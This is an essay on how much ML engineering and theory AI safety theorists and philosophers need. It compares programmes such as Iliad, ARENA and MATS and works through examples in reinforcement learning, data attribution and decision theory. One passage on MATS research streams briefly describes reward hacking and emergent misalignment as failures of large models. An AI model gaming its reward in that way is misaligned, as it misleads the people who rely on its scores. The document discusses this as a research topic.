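A switch like this could explain why some abilities appear abruptly during training. But developers train networks by gradient descent, which follows a single path through the weights and doesn't assign probabilities to every possible setting of them, so a result about Bayesian learners may or may not carry over. The Fields Institute course covers the comparison in its week on deep learning theory. A mathematician who knew the formula but not the training method might not realise that the comparison was needed.

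Data attribution is the study of which training examples cause which behaviour. If a model outputs one number and learns from the examples 2, 4 and 9, the best output, judged by squared error, is their average, 5. Without the 9 it would be 3. Retraining a large model without each example in turn would take far too much computation, so statisticians use influence functions, which estimate the change from the slope and curvature of the loss. At an output of 5, the 9 contributes a slope of 8 (ignoring its sign) and the total curvature is 6, so the estimated drop from removing the 9 is 8/6 ≈ 1.33, which gives an output of 3.67. The estimate is rough with three examples, but it improves when each example is a small part of the data.

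The textbook formula for influence functions divides by the curvature of the loss, which is zero at the minimum of w⁴. The loss of a large network is flat in many directions, so the formula breaks down for the systems that matter most. Iliad therefore teaches two alternatives, one that averages over many weight settings and another that follows the training run step by step. Someone who learned influence functions in a statistics course could write a correct proof that assumes a single, sharply curved minimum, then apply it to a network without one. This is about the best argument for the middle position, because avoiding the mistake requires knowing what trained networks are like but doesn't require any engineering.

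Studying general learning theory doesn't necessarily give a researcher a working knowledge of deep learning. In *Announcement* (2025), Gergely and Kōshin offered a six-week online course, at four hours a week, for people at the level of a mathematics undergraduate. The course was meant as a first step towards work like Kosoy's, and its topics included bandit problems, the number of examples a learner needs, and decision-making with incomplete information. None of these is specific to neural networks. The course would suit someone who wants to work on Kosoy's agenda, but a future ARC fellow would still have to study deep learning separately.

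### One problem, proved or programmed

On the reinforcement learning day, students choose whether to prove results or implement them in code. Both options cover the simplest case, in which the environment has few enough states for the learner to keep a table with an entry for each.

Suppose an agent starts in state 1. Staying there gives a reward of 1 per step. Moving to state 2 gives no reward on that step, but a reward of 2 on every later step. The discount factor is 0.9, so a reward loses a tenth of its worth for each step of delay. The value of a state is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get from there.

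In state 2 the agent can only stay. It gets 2 now and is then in state 2 again, one step later, so V₂ = 2 + 0.9V₂. This gives 0.1V₂ = 2, and V₂ = 20. In state 1 it takes the better of two options:

V₁ = max(1 + 0.9V₁, 0 + 0.9 × 20)

Moving immediately is worth 18, staying forever is worth 10, and staying for one step before moving is worth 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2. So V₁ = 18, and the agent should move immediately. Equations like these, which express the value of each state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it, are called Bellman equations.

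The equations for two states are easy to solve by hand. For a large environment, a computer can start with a guess for every state and repeatedly feed the guesses into the right-hand side of the equations. Each pass through the table is called a sweep.

| Sweep | Staying in state 1 | Moving to state 2 | V₁ | V₂ | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 18 |
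| 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 16.2 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 3.42 | 3.42 | 5.42 | 14.58 |

Staying looks better for the first two sweeps because the estimates don't yet reflect how long state 2 keeps giving rewards. From the third sweep on, moving looks better.

A student on the proof route would show why each sweep shrinks the largest error by a factor of 0.9. Suppose the entries in two tables of guesses differ by at most d. For a given action, a sweep multiplies the guess for the next state by 0.9 and adds the same reward in both tables, so the results differ by at most 0.9d. Since this holds for every action, the values of the best actions also differ by at most 0.9d. If one table holds the true values, a sweep leaves it unchanged because those values solve the equations, so the largest error in the other table falls to at most 0.9 times what it was.

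The error therefore drops below 0.01 after 73 sweeps, since 20 × 0.9⁷³ ≈ 0.009. The equations have only one solution. If there were two, a sweep would leave both unchanged, so the distance d between them would be at most 0.9d, which is possible only if d = 0. Lecture slides from Tulane University derive these facts from Banach's fixed point theorem, which covers any update that shrinks distances by a constant factor. Garrabrant wanted newcomers at MIRI to understand this theorem, among other fixed point theorems, so a reader of the older syllabus would already know the main idea.

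Students on this route also study policy iteration, which starts with a complete plan instead of a table of guesses. If the plan is always to stay, the exact values are 10 and 20. Moving from the first state would then be worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, more than the 10 from staying, so the agent changes its plan. No further change helps, so one improvement is enough to reach the exact values that the sweeps only approach. Iliad asks students to prove that policy iteration converges in general and to prove how fast.

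The coding route follows the first day of ARENA's reinforcement learning material. Students write these methods in Python for small grid worlds, in which an agent moves from square to square. For the two-state example, a student would store the rewards and possible moves in arrays, write the sweep as a loop, and see the values in the table settle at 18 and 20. The student would then program Q-learning, where the agent isn't given the rewards or the effects of its actions and has to estimate the value of each action by trying it.

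A first attempt at Q-learning on this example could easily fail. Suppose every estimate starts at 0 and the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate. If it happens to stay in state 1 on its first step, it collects 1, its estimate for staying rises above 0, and it never tries moving. The estimate climbs towards 10, and the agent never discovers the 18. Someone on the proof route meets the same problem as a condition in a theorem, which says that Q-learning converges only if the agent keeps trying every action. That condition is easy to read past, but quite hard to forget after watching an agent get stuck in the wrong state.

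Neither route involves a neural network. With a table, correcting the estimate for one state doesn't change the others. In a network the states share weights, so correcting one estimate shifts others, sometimes in the wrong direction. The proof that errors shrink by a factor of 0.9 then no longer applies. A theorist who stopped after this day would know the clean theory of reinforcement learning but could be badly wrong about how it works in language models.

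### Who gets in, and what they thought of it

Iliad selects students mainly for mathematical expertise, usually shown by a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. It also considers research experience, general competence and motivation. Iliad told applicants for the courses from August 2026 onwards that it would select them on "estimated mathematical strength." Deep learning is therefore not listed as an entry requirement, although it comes first in the list of technical prerequisites.

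The April cohort had 16 students from 40 applicants. The organisers' answers to prospective applicants suggest that the bar was moderate. They said that one person, who had taken two university courses in calculus and one in probability and had taught themselves linear algebra and real analysis, would probably have got in. They told a student with no research experience or job history that they could list the technical books they had read. When someone asked under Iliad's *Announcing* whether a physics degree and some proof-based coursework would be enough, the reply was "Yes sufficient! Claude can fill in the rest."

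That reply was at least partly a joke, but it suggests that the organisers don't see gaps in background knowledge as a serious obstacle. A motivated physicist with an AI tutor can learn what a loss function is before the first day. Getting in has since become harder, though Iliad also says that the number of places is growing quickly.

The Iliad Fellowship is much more selective. Iliad says competitive candidates are doctoral or postdoctoral researchers in mathematics, physics or a related field, or have equivalent experience, although it doesn't require the degree. The organisers told one applicant that it is hard to get in without either substantial experience in mathematically heavy research or doing well at the Intensive.

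In addition to its autumn cohort, Iliad (2026) opened three more Fellowship cohorts, starting in October, November and December and lasting 11 to 14 weeks. It reasoned that timelines are short, so people should join the field as soon as possible. MIRI stopped funding agent foundations out of a similar concern about timelines, but Iliad still thinks mathematics can help in time. A three-month fellowship leaves little time to learn deep learning from scratch, so it makes sense to spend a month teaching it beforehand.

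Iliad reports that most April participants liked the Intensive and would recommend it, but that there were complaints about uneven teaching quality and some participants doubted the choice of topics. A reader of the published materials also objected, surprised that the course didn't cite a critique the reader had written of one argument. According to that argument, an agent who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off, so an agent that reliably avoids such losses must act as if it had a consistent utility function.

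With a day for each topic, omissions like that are hard to avoid. Iliad describes its first two learning days as lightning tours. A student who spends six and a half hours on singular learning theory will learn what it is for, but not how to do research in it. The course began only in April 2026, so it is too early to say whether its graduates do better theoretical work than people who skipped it.

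### Research that needs both proof and experiment

Three streams in the MATS Theory track illustrate why theorists need this middle amount of ML. Riechers and Shai, of the research group Simplex, study how a network that predicts the next word represents what is probably generating the text. Their fellows can be strong in mathematical modelling, ML engineering or both. According to MATS, the mentors meet them in person early on to teach the theoretical and technical background. A mathematician can therefore join without being an engineer, but must learn the technical side in the first weeks.

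Mentors in the stream on theories of deep learning work much as physicists do, by replacing a complicated system with one simple enough to solve. They use an extended version of the reinforcement learning perceptron, a single artificial node that learns from rewards. They hope to explain several failures of large models this way. One is emergent misalignment, where a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. Another is reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

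The stream lists only mathematics as a requirement, but a fellow has to understand the phenomenon in full-sized models well enough to tell which features the simple model must keep. If a perceptron reproduced reward hacking for a reason that never arises in a language model, the analysis would be good mathematics but would not explain reward hacking in language models.

Another stream is about when AI systems can prove that their answers are correct. It draws on probabilistic proofs, in which a checker with little computing power can become nearly certain that an answer is correct by asking a few random questions. A classic example is checking whether C is the product of two large matrices, A and B. The checker picks a random list r of zeros and ones and compares A × (B × r) with C × r. If C is wrong, each test has at least a one-half chance of revealing the error. Twenty tests miss an error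 less than once in a million times, and together they take far less work than multiplying two very large matrices.

The stream's results are mainly theoretical, but the researchers test their intuitions on frontier models and on tiny networks that they compare to fruit flies. Even when theory shows that a convincing proof exists for every correct answer, training may not produce a model that finds those proofs. A small experiment is often the quickest way to get a first indication of whether it does. To run one, a theorist needs to be able to train a small network and interpret the results, which is roughly what Iliad's engineering day prepares people for.

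### Studying first or starting from a problem

People who can't get a place on a course have to rely on general guides. Most of these are from 2021 to 2023, before AI could do much of the programming, and they say little about theory. Charlie Rogers-Smith's *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022) tells everyone who plans to do empirical work to learn basic deep learning. He begins his section on theory by apologizing for not knowing much about it. For people who want to try conceptual research, he says only that it "might be useful" to learn basic deep learning before reading about alignment.

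He defines basic deep learning as Python, linear algebra, calculus and probability, followed by a practical course and a series of lectures. He thinks students can comfortably start the deep learning after a semester of university mathematics. He suggests they test whether theory suits them by spending about 50 hours reading on one topic and another 50 trying to say something new about it. He warns that theorists acquire fewer transferable skills and have less credibility outside the alignment community. Learning some ML makes it easier to find other work, which is a reason to do it even if it never helps the research.

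*AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, says the sign that someone would suit theory is a very strong background in mathematics or theoretical computer science. This guide doesn't add much independent support, because it credits Rogers-Smith's guide for help. The *Alignment 201 curriculum* (2022), a reading course on current research, expected more knowledge of ML. It assumed that readers had taken a course in deep learning and another in reinforcement learning, and advised most people to get considerably more ML experience before reading all of it. But it was for alignment researchers in general, most of whom do experiments.

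Wentworth wrote for theorists, and his advice on how to learn ML is more useful than any of these. He considers courses that teach students to call ready-made tools "basically useless" for theory, because most of the value comes from understanding how the tools work internally. He recommends building as much as possible from scratch, and suggests an old-fashioned course in which students work out by hand the gradients that software now calculates.

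A network with two weights that outputs b × a × x shows what they might learn from this. Suppose it is trained on the single example x = 2, with correct answer 6. If both weights start at 0, the output is 0 and the loss is 36. The slope for a is 2 × (−6) × b × 2, which is 0 because b is 0, and the slope for b is 0 because a is 0, so gradient descent never changes the weights. A network that outputs w × x has a slope of −24 when w is 0 and learns without difficulty. So adding a layer can change how a network learns even when it doesn't change what the network can compute, and the starting weights matter. Iliad's day on training dynamics covers the same theme with deeper networks of this type.

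Jacob Hilton of ARC has put together a more demanding deep learning curriculum of papers and exercises on topics relevant to aligning language models. He meant it for people who already know the basics, and warned that most of them would find it hard without a mentor. There are no official solutions, so someone working alone may not be able to tell whether an answer is right. For a theorist it is probably best as a source of exercises on particular topics.

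Wentworth's complete programme is very large, covering mechanics, microeconomics, causality, control theory, biology and much else besides ML. In the comments on the *Study Guide*, he estimated that most of it had taken him five or six years, starting in high school. A reader replied that nobody could cover the list in a reasonable time and that newcomers would do better to find a mentor.

The alternative is to start from a problem. On this view, a newcomer learns the obvious prerequisites, such as linear algebra, probability and algorithms, picks a small question that other researchers have already isolated, and learns everything else as needed. People in an established science know from experience which mathematics is useful, but nobody knows this yet for alignment, so somebody who studies everything that might help could spend years without working on the problem. Textbooks also don't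 teach the hardest step, which is deciding what property an AI system should have before trying to define it formally.

Richard Ngo's *AGI safety career advice* (2023) supports this approach for deep learning. He thinks people from physics and mathematics often overestimate how much theory they need, because deep learning is a much shallower field than their own. In his view, they can begin research with first-year undergraduate mathematics and fill the gaps as they go, though coding is a much more important prerequisite. He had experimental research in mind. A theorist who wants to prove something about training dynamics will need a lot more mathematics than that, but could still start with basic ML and learn the rest as needed.

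Learning as needed works only for people who can tell what they need. Wentworth argues persuasively that the first exposure to a subject is the most valuable, because afterwards a person at least knows what to look up. A statistician who has heard once that trained networks have flat minima will think to check for them before relying on an influence function. Theorists can therefore spend a few weeks surveying deep learning and leave the rest until a problem requires it. Iliad's published modules suit this approach fairly well, since each lists its prerequisites and has a fast track. A complexity theorist who wants to work on debate could begin with the material for the day on debate and return to singular learning theory only if a proof depended on how the debaters were trained.

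## The view that theorists should also train as ML engineers

Iliad spends one of its 19 days on engineering. On a more demanding view, theorists should spend a month or more learning to build, train and debug models, so that they can run their own experiment from start to finish.

The main argument for training theorists as ML engineers is speed. Suppose a theorist conjectures that small networks of a certain kind always learn the simpler of two rules, and she needs eight rounds of experiment and revision to find out what is true. If a colleague can run one experiment a week for her, the work takes two months. If she can code and run each one herself in half a day, it takes four days. She will probably also test more ideas, including half-formed ones she wouldn't take to a busy colleague.

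Engineering skills also give a theorist more places to work and more potential collaborators. MATS describes its Empirical track as its largest and as the most common way into technical AI safety research. People can apply to several tracks at once, so a mathematician who can run experiments can apply to both Theory and Empirical.

ARENA is the best-documented example of this training. Its stated mission is to give people the ML engineering skills, community and confidence to contribute directly to technical AI safety. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025), which announces an £817,200 grant to the programme, also describes the aim as preparing people for technical roles. Neither organisation claims that every theorist needs the course.

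### Five weeks at ARENA

ARENA's ninth course ran in London from 5 October to 6 November 2026, with about 30 places. Applicants filled in a form, took a coding test and had an interview. ARENA asked for good Python and some university mathematics. It paid for travel, housing and food, but offered no stipend.

In its report on the previous winter's course, ARENA described the coding test as similar to LeetCode, a website of short programming puzzles. A typical puzzle is to write a program that quickly finds two numbers in a list that add up to a given total. One solution goes through the list once, stores the numbers seen so far, and checks whether each new number adds up to the total with a stored one. A mathematician may see this immediately, but she still has to write working Python. This test is a bigger obstacle for a theorist who has never programmed than for one who has never studied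 ML.

Those who got in received about eight hours of preparatory reading and exercises on PyTorch, linear algebra and einops, a tool for rearranging arrays of numbers. That is enough time to review Python and linear algebra but not to learn them.

The optional first week covers the basics of neural networks, including backpropagation, which calculates the slope of the loss for every weight by working backwards through the layers. Participants also study optimisers, the rules that turn those slopes into changes in the weights. This may be the week's most useful topic for a theorist, because a theorem about the path that plain gradient descent takes may not hold for a network trained with Adam, an optimiser on the syllabus and long a standard choice for language models. In the example of a network with one weight, the slope was −16, and gradient descent with a step size of 0.05 moved the weight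 by 0.8. Adam divides each slope by an estimate of its recent size, so with the same step size its first step would be about 0.05 whether the slope were −16 or −0.16.

In the second week, participants build GPT-2 and then study what happens inside models like it. One exercise repeats a well-known experiment on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 correctly continues with "Mary". To find which parts of the network are responsible, participants run it on a similar sentence with different names and copy one part's activity from that run into the original. If this removes the model's preference for "Mary", that part matters.

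Participants also learn to use linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a piece of information from a network's internal activity. A theorist of agency could use them on one of Dovetail's problems, which starts from a theorem that a sufficiently capable agent must contain a model of its environment. She could train a small agent in a grid world and test whether a probe can recover the contents of squares the agent can't currently see. Success would not prove that the agent uses this information, so she would then alter the relevant activity and check whether the agent's moves change to match.

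The third week, on reinforcement learning, begins with basic methods like those in Iliad's coding exercises and goes on to methods that developers use on language models. In one of these, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes each answer more or less likely depending on how its reward compares with the group's average. Suppose four answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ 1.7 and each wrong answer scores about −0.6. If every reward were 10 points higher, the scores would be the same. If all four answers were right, every score would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them.

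A theorist could work this out from the formula in a few minutes, without writing any code, though someone who pictures a trained model as an agent collecting as much reward as it can might not expect it. Implementing the method also gives experience of how training goes wrong in practice, which is harder to get from a formula.

In the fourth week, participants learn to evaluate models. They write a multiple-choice test, run it with UK AISI's Inspect software, and build an agent from a language model. A theorist would learn how researchers turn a vague property such as honesty into something they can measure. She might also contribute, because evaluations need statistics. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points, so a second model that gets 75 right may be no better. After the summer course, some participants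 told ARENA that they wanted more guidance on baselines and statistical significance.

ARENA strongly encourages participants to replicate a paper for the research project in the last week, but it will also support a well-defined idea of their own. That week could be the most valuable one for a theorist, who could test one of her own conjectures with an experienced engineer nearby.

The syllabus has almost no learning theory apart from the fundamentals of reinforcement learning, and no agent foundations. Some people on the summer course asked for material on debate, which UK AISI wants complexity theorists to work on, but the autumn syllabus doesn't list it. Five weeks at ARENA wouldn't help a newcomer meet the entry requirements for working with Kosoy or Demski, since both ask for skill in writing proofs.

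### What participants gained

The most recent results are for ARENA's eighth course, which ran from 25 May to 26 June 2026. According to ARENA, 571 people applied, 27 started and 26 finished. Twelve of the 26 had a doctorate or were studying for one, in fields including epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. Eight came from AI safety work or fellowships, and only four had spent more than a year as professional software engineers. ARENA doesn't give the number of theorists.

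ARENA asked all 26 participants to rate their own skills out of ten before the first day and again on the last day. It also asked how long they would have needed to learn each week's material alone.

| Week | Confidence in the subject | Confidence in one task | Estimated time to learn alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network basics | 5.7 → 8.0 | Using PyTorch: 4.3 → 7.0 | 2.6 weeks |
| Transformers and interpretability | 3.7 → 6.3 | Finding which parts of a network do a job: 4.3 → 7.9 | 2.4 weeks |
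| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 → 6.0 | Building a Q-learning agent with a neural network: 3.3 → 7.9 | 3.3 weeks |
| Evaluations | 3.7 → 7.3 | Designing an evaluation: 5.0 → 8.1 | 1.3 weeks |

Participants' confidence in building one kind of reinforcement learning agent rose by 4.6 points, but their confidence in reinforcement learning as a whole rose by only 3. The gap would make sense if they learned particular techniques well and also discovered how much more there was to know. Some participants struggled with the pace and got through only about half of the interpretability material.

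This evidence is fairly weak. ARENA relied on participants' own ratings of their skills, and people who have just enjoyed a demanding course (they rated it 8.8 out of 10) may overrate themselves. There was also no comparison group, such as applicants who narrowly missed a place. Most participants had strong academic records and wanted to work in the field, so they would probably have learned some of this anyway. Looking back, most thought their initial ratings had been about right, but a significant minority thought they had been too low, which would make the true gains smaller.

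As a rough comparison, the winter course had 29 participants, including seven software engineers and seven people who had or were pursuing doctorates. They reported gains to ARENA similar to the summer group's, from 3.7 to 7.0 in interpretability and from 4.0 to 7.0 in reinforcement learning. So the more academic summer group, which is probably closer to a group of theorists, seems to have learned about as much, though it started lower in reinforcement learning and finished lower in both subjects.

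The career results are weak evidence of the course's effect. Six participants had full-time AI safety jobs lined up when the summer course ended, but all six had received their offers before it began. Another six were in hiring processes, and ARENA attributes two of these to the participants' time there. Eight more were applying for jobs, five planned to, and one was going into a neighbouring field. Alumni of earlier courses have gone on to MATS and to jobs at UK AISI and at Apollo Research and METR, which test AI models for dangerous behaviour, but there is no comparison group to show how many would have done so without the course.

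Only about one in 21 applicants started the summer course, so a theorist who follows the advice to do ARENA will usually have to study its published materials alone. Participants' estimates for the four taught weeks add up to 9.6 weeks of studying alone, roughly the length of a visiting post at ARC. It might take longer, because one participant valued the course mainly for the structure and motivation to get through the material. A theorist studying alone could reasonably begin with neural network basics and reinforcement learning, which would take an estimated six weeks, and leave interpretability and evaluations until a project needs them.

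### What the MATS Empirical track asks for

The Empirical track is more demanding than ARENA's coding test. According to MATS, applicants must above all be able to plan and run experiments on language models or similar systems, and build quickly on the results. This usually requires strong Python skills, with and without AI coding tools, and familiarity with the computing infrastructure for running models at moderate scale. Fellows must also be able to judge which experiments are worth running and explain how their work would reduce the risks from advanced AI.

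MATS gives less weight to education and seniority here than in its other tracks, and past fellows have ranged from undergraduates to senior researchers in industry. So the original theorems that Kosoy asks for would help an applicant only a little without experimental work to show as well. In a month at ARENA, an applicant would learn much of the Python and get some experience with infrastructure, but would spend only about a week choosing and designing a research project.

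Some mentors would rather teach judgement than fast execution. Arthur Conmy, who leads a stream on testing interpretability methods, says in his MATS listing that he finds it easier to steer a fellow's project than to teach someone from scratch to execute quickly. The basics of PyTorch may take only weeks to learn, but learning to work quickly with them evidently takes longer. The stream run by Anthropic's researchers gives fellows about a week to try projects before ranking them. A fellow who spent that week getting the code to run would learn little about which projects were promising.

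A theorist who wants to keep the Empirical track open needs more than a reading knowledge of ML, and probably more than a single bootcamp. Meeting the track's requirements does little for a theorist who is sure she wants to prove theorems about trust between reasoners.

### Roman Leventov's objection

In 2023 Roman Leventov, who had spent ten years as a software engineer, published *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* (SERI MATS is now called MATS). He was frustrated to see future alignment researchers take ML courses that were largely about engineering. He thought these courses didn't help researchers unless they were going into interpretability, and that the researchers should have paid much more attention to cognitive science. He also wanted MATS to teach philosophy of science, because independent researchers in a young field have to judge for themselves which methods and questions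 are sound.

Leventov also thought newcomers paid too much attention to language models, since ML approaches come and go. He cited a prediction by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, that within five years nobody would use models that generate text one piece at a time. The five years are not quite over, but such models still dominate in late 2026, so this is now the weakest part of his case.

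One reader replied that the letter was "just wrong" in several ways. The reader argued that engineering teaches people how complex systems behave and forces them to think concretely. Software engineers can also run experiments so quickly, the reader added, that it becomes harder to stay wrong. The reader also thought that solving alignment for current systems would be excellent practice for whatever came next.

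Leventov clarified that he meant ML engineering in particular. He agreed that it is useful to know how engineers make systems robust, but thought it inefficient to learn this from one's own mistakes rather than from reading about other people's. He thought reading some of the literature on resilient systems would give alignment researchers more useful insights than years of hands-on practice. He limited this claim to fairly theoretical research, and accepted that people who build AI systems need the practice.

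A comment on the same letter describes how someone working from the MATS office spent a weekend building a system that asked ChatGPT to interpret individual nodes in a network. It found meaningful correlations for only one or two nodes in fifty. The builder concluded that asking which concept each node stands for was inadequate, and that researchers needed much better theory before they could automate such work. The builder admitted that this wasn't news, but said it had never been "shoved in my face" before. Leventov could fairly say that a paper would have taught the same lesson in an hour, but his critic could answer that the builder already knew it in theory and took it seriously only after the weekend.

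In *Which ML skills are useful for finding a new AIS research agenda?*, a software engineer looking for a new alignment agenda listed four lessons that had seemed worthwhile after about 13 days of catching up on ML and mathematics, including building GPT-2. Three were facts that anyone could learn by reading, such as that GPT's training scores the model only on predicting the next piece of text. The fourth was a sense that nobody really knows why these methods work, along with the experience of trying different settings and learning only afterwards which ones did well. One reply recommended reading ML papers, and another recommended the mathematics of probabilistic models. Most of what the engineer valued didn't require practice, which supports Leventov. But the engineer learned all of it in less than two weeks, so a theorist could get some practice without giving up much time.

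Leventov would have researchers learn one or more general theories of deep learning instead of rebuilding GPT and learning PyTorch. His *A multi-disciplinary view on AI safety research* lists ten such theories. He wants different people to understand different theories deeply and then work in teams, whereas Wentworth recommends a shallow acquaintance with many subjects.

The spline theory of deep learning, one of the ten, shows what such a theory can offer. Suppose one node outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, a second outputs x − 1 when that is positive and 0 otherwise, and the network adds the two. The network's output is 0 when x is below 0, rises with a slope of 1 between 0 and 1, and rises with a slope of 2 after that. Any network made of layers of nodes like these divides its possible inputs into regions and follows a linear formula in each. Someone could train a hundred such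 networks without noticing this, but the proof establishes it for all of them.

But GPT-2's nodes use a smooth curve in place of the sharp corner at 0, so the exact result doesn't apply to it. A participant in ARENA's second week has to code that curve, while a theorist who had studied only theory could easily overlook it. She could also learn about it by carefully reading a description of GPT-2, so the example supports knowing the details of real models more than it supports a month of programming.

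It is also unclear how much these theories explain. Jesse Hoogland, who surveyed the subject as a MATS fellow, wrote that most results in deep learning theory "are not actually deep, about learning, or even theories." He thought classical learning theory made the wrong assumptions and pursued the wrong objectives. *Quick Paper Review*, a discussion of a more recent paper that predicts a scientific theory of deep learning, lists the objection that theory is still very far from explaining large language models. The paper replies that researchers may find local theories that explain parts of a model's behaviour, and that basic theory can supply useful concepts before then. That hope is reasonable, but a theorist who follows Leventov's advice could still spend months on a theory that turns out not to describe the systems she cares about.

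Leventov's criticism applies less to ARENA than to the courses he had in mind. He objected to spending a long time on very simple networks and on random forests, an older method that combines many decision trees. ARENA covers simple networks in an optional week and spends most of the remaining time on language models.

Another reader pointed out that MATS exists partly to place people at organisations such as Anthropic and Redwood Research, where the work is mostly experimental. Leventov agreed that people who join a team with a clear agenda need philosophy of science less. The director of MATS replied that some alumni also go into academia or independent research, and that mentors have the final say on the training specific to their streams. A future MATS theorist should therefore check what her preferred mentors ask for before spending a month on engineering.

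## What philosophers and conceptual researchers are told

A mathematician can contribute proofs before learning ML engineering, but a moral philosopher may have neither proofs nor code to offer, so advice to do the mathematics first and learn ML later doesn't help her much. Philosophers' questions also vary widely in how much they depend on facts about ML.

Someone could work for years on whether a being without conscious experience can matter morally and never need to know how developers train a network. Answering questions about rational choice often requires one or two facts about ML. Suppose two copies of an AI system must each decide, without communicating, whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Defecting yields 1 more whatever the other copy does, so one school of decision theory recommends it. A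 rival school treats an agent's own choice as evidence about what its copy will do. If the copies choose alike with probability p, the expected payoff is 3p for cooperating and p + 4(1 − p) for defecting, so cooperating is better when p is above 2/3. Philosophers can argue about which school is right without knowing any ML, but the value of p for two copies of a real language model depends on how randomly the model picks its words and how much the copies' instructions differ.

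Whether a particular chatbot counts as an agent depends even more on such facts. For instance, it may matter whether training rewarded the chatbot for reaching goals over many steps or only for predicting text.

### Three philosophical streams at MATS

Three streams in the MATS Theory track suit philosophers who don't do formal work, and none of the three mentors currently makes proofs a general requirement. The track's general description could easily put philosophers off, though, because MATS asks for "serious mathematical maturity" and the only philosophers it mentions among past strong candidates are formal ones, who work with logic and probability. Applicants have to complete an evaluation for the track as well as apply to particular streams, so an ethicist with no formal training should probably ask MATS what that evaluation contains.

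Richard Ngo, who used to work on alignment at DeepMind and on governance at OpenAI, studies how agents model, threaten and merge with one another. His MATS listing, *Richard Ngo*, has "No required qualifications". He wants very clear and curious thinkers, and is excited by people who have written great blog posts or done creative projects. He expects the best candidates to have something interesting to say about his existing work. In what appears to be an earlier version of the listing, Ngo described abstract work towards a theory of "coalitional agency" and thought it mainly suited people with strong mathematical backgrounds.

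Some of his fellows' projects still require mathematics. One treated a person's past, present and future selves as players in a game with partly conflicting interests, which takes some game theory. Another extended results on Löbian cooperation to probabilities. In the original setting, each of two programs cooperates if it can prove that the other will. If there were a proof that both cooperate, both programs would find it and therefore cooperate. Their proof system can establish this conditional, and by Löb's theorem it can then prove that both cooperate, so they do. A philosopher could follow this without any ML, but she would need to be good at logic to work out what happens when each program assigns only 95% probability to the other's cooperation.

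Patrick Butlin runs the stream on AI welfare and moral status. He is a philosopher of mind at Eleos AI, a non-profit that studies the potential well-being of AI systems. In *Patrick Butlin*, he accepts both philosophical and empirical projects and asks for a background that fits the project. Philosophers need to show "near-professional skills", and published papers help. He doesn't ask them to know ML, though a deep understanding of current research on AI welfare would make them stand out. People who propose experiments must be able to run rigorous ones on language models independently. In what looks like an older version, he similarly wanted a strong background in one relevant area, such as ethics, philosophy of mind, cognitive science or experiments on language models.

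His sample questions require different amounts of ML knowledge. One is whether agents without consciousness can be moral patients (beings whose interests count morally). Another is what would make a language model's persona, such as the helpful assistant users talk to, a moral patient. To answer the second, a philosopher has to know that the same network can produce many characters and run thousands of conversations at once, and that developers can alter the assistant by training the network further. Otherwise she might assume there is one candidate for moral status when there could be thousands, or none that lasts longer than a conversation.

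Caspar Oesterheld of Redwood Research leads the stream on conceptual reasoning, which means reasoning about questions where nobody can check the answer but people can still make progress by argument. *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)* describes his plan to improve how AI models reason about subjects such as theoretical alignment and decision theory, where he expects developers' usual training to do little. The section on the fellows he is looking for contains only the word "None". That may mean that he has no requirements, or just that he had nothing to add, so the description of the work is a better guide to what to learn. Fellows spend much of their time either creating datasets, which takes conceptual reasoning and which a philosopher could do with little ML, or doing ML engineering, in which they try out ways to train models and measure whether the models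 improve.

One dataset, LMCA, illustrates the philosophical work. Redwood and Anthropic presented it in August 2026 as one of three tests of conceptual reasoning. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, experts rate arguments on seven dimensions, including centrality, strength and correctness, and discuss their large disagreements. A model then rates the same arguments, and its score is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average. The benchmark's creators estimate the highest achievable score at about 85.

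Suppose the experts give three arguments average ratings of 2, 5 and 8, and a model gives them 3, 4 and 8. The correlation is about 0.94, so the model scores 94. A model that gave them 4, 7 and 10 would score 100 even though it rated every argument two points too high, because correlation ignores a constant difference. Anyone who builds or interprets such a test needs to know this, but it is elementary statistics and requires no knowledge of neural networks.

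### Fellowships outside MATS

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, ran a fellowship for philosophers. It offered doctoral students and postdocs a $60,000 grant to work on conceptual problems from January to August (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks, 2022, *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety*). CAIS recruited philosophers, according to its *About Us*, because the field's concepts were still "nebulous, imprecise, and ill-defined" and philosophers are trained to clarify concepts.

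*CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023*, the programme's description, sets no ML prerequisite. CAIS intended fellows to gain an in-depth understanding of AI safety after they arrived. Of the 13 guest speakers, four were AI researchers, including Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah of DeepMind, and nine were philosophers and ethicists.

Two of the resulting papers needed very different amounts of ML. Elliott Thornley's *There are No Coherence Theorems*, whose argument requires no ML, criticises the argument Iliad teaches about losing trades and utility functions. Thornley considers agents whose preferences have gaps. Someone might prefer a holiday in Rome plus £10 to the same holiday without the £10, but have no preference between either of these and a holiday in Oslo. She could swap Rome plus £10 for Oslo, then swap Oslo for plain Rome, and end up £10 worse off. Thornley points out that she can avoid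 this by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She can do this without filling the gaps in her preferences, so she doesn't need a utility function to avoid losing trades.

Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* sets out conditions under which part of a language model represents a property of its input, such as whether a sentence is about the past. Harding applies the conditions with probes, which ARENA also teaches. The model must also use the information a probe finds. A non-engineer could write this paper, but would need a good reading knowledge of interpretability.

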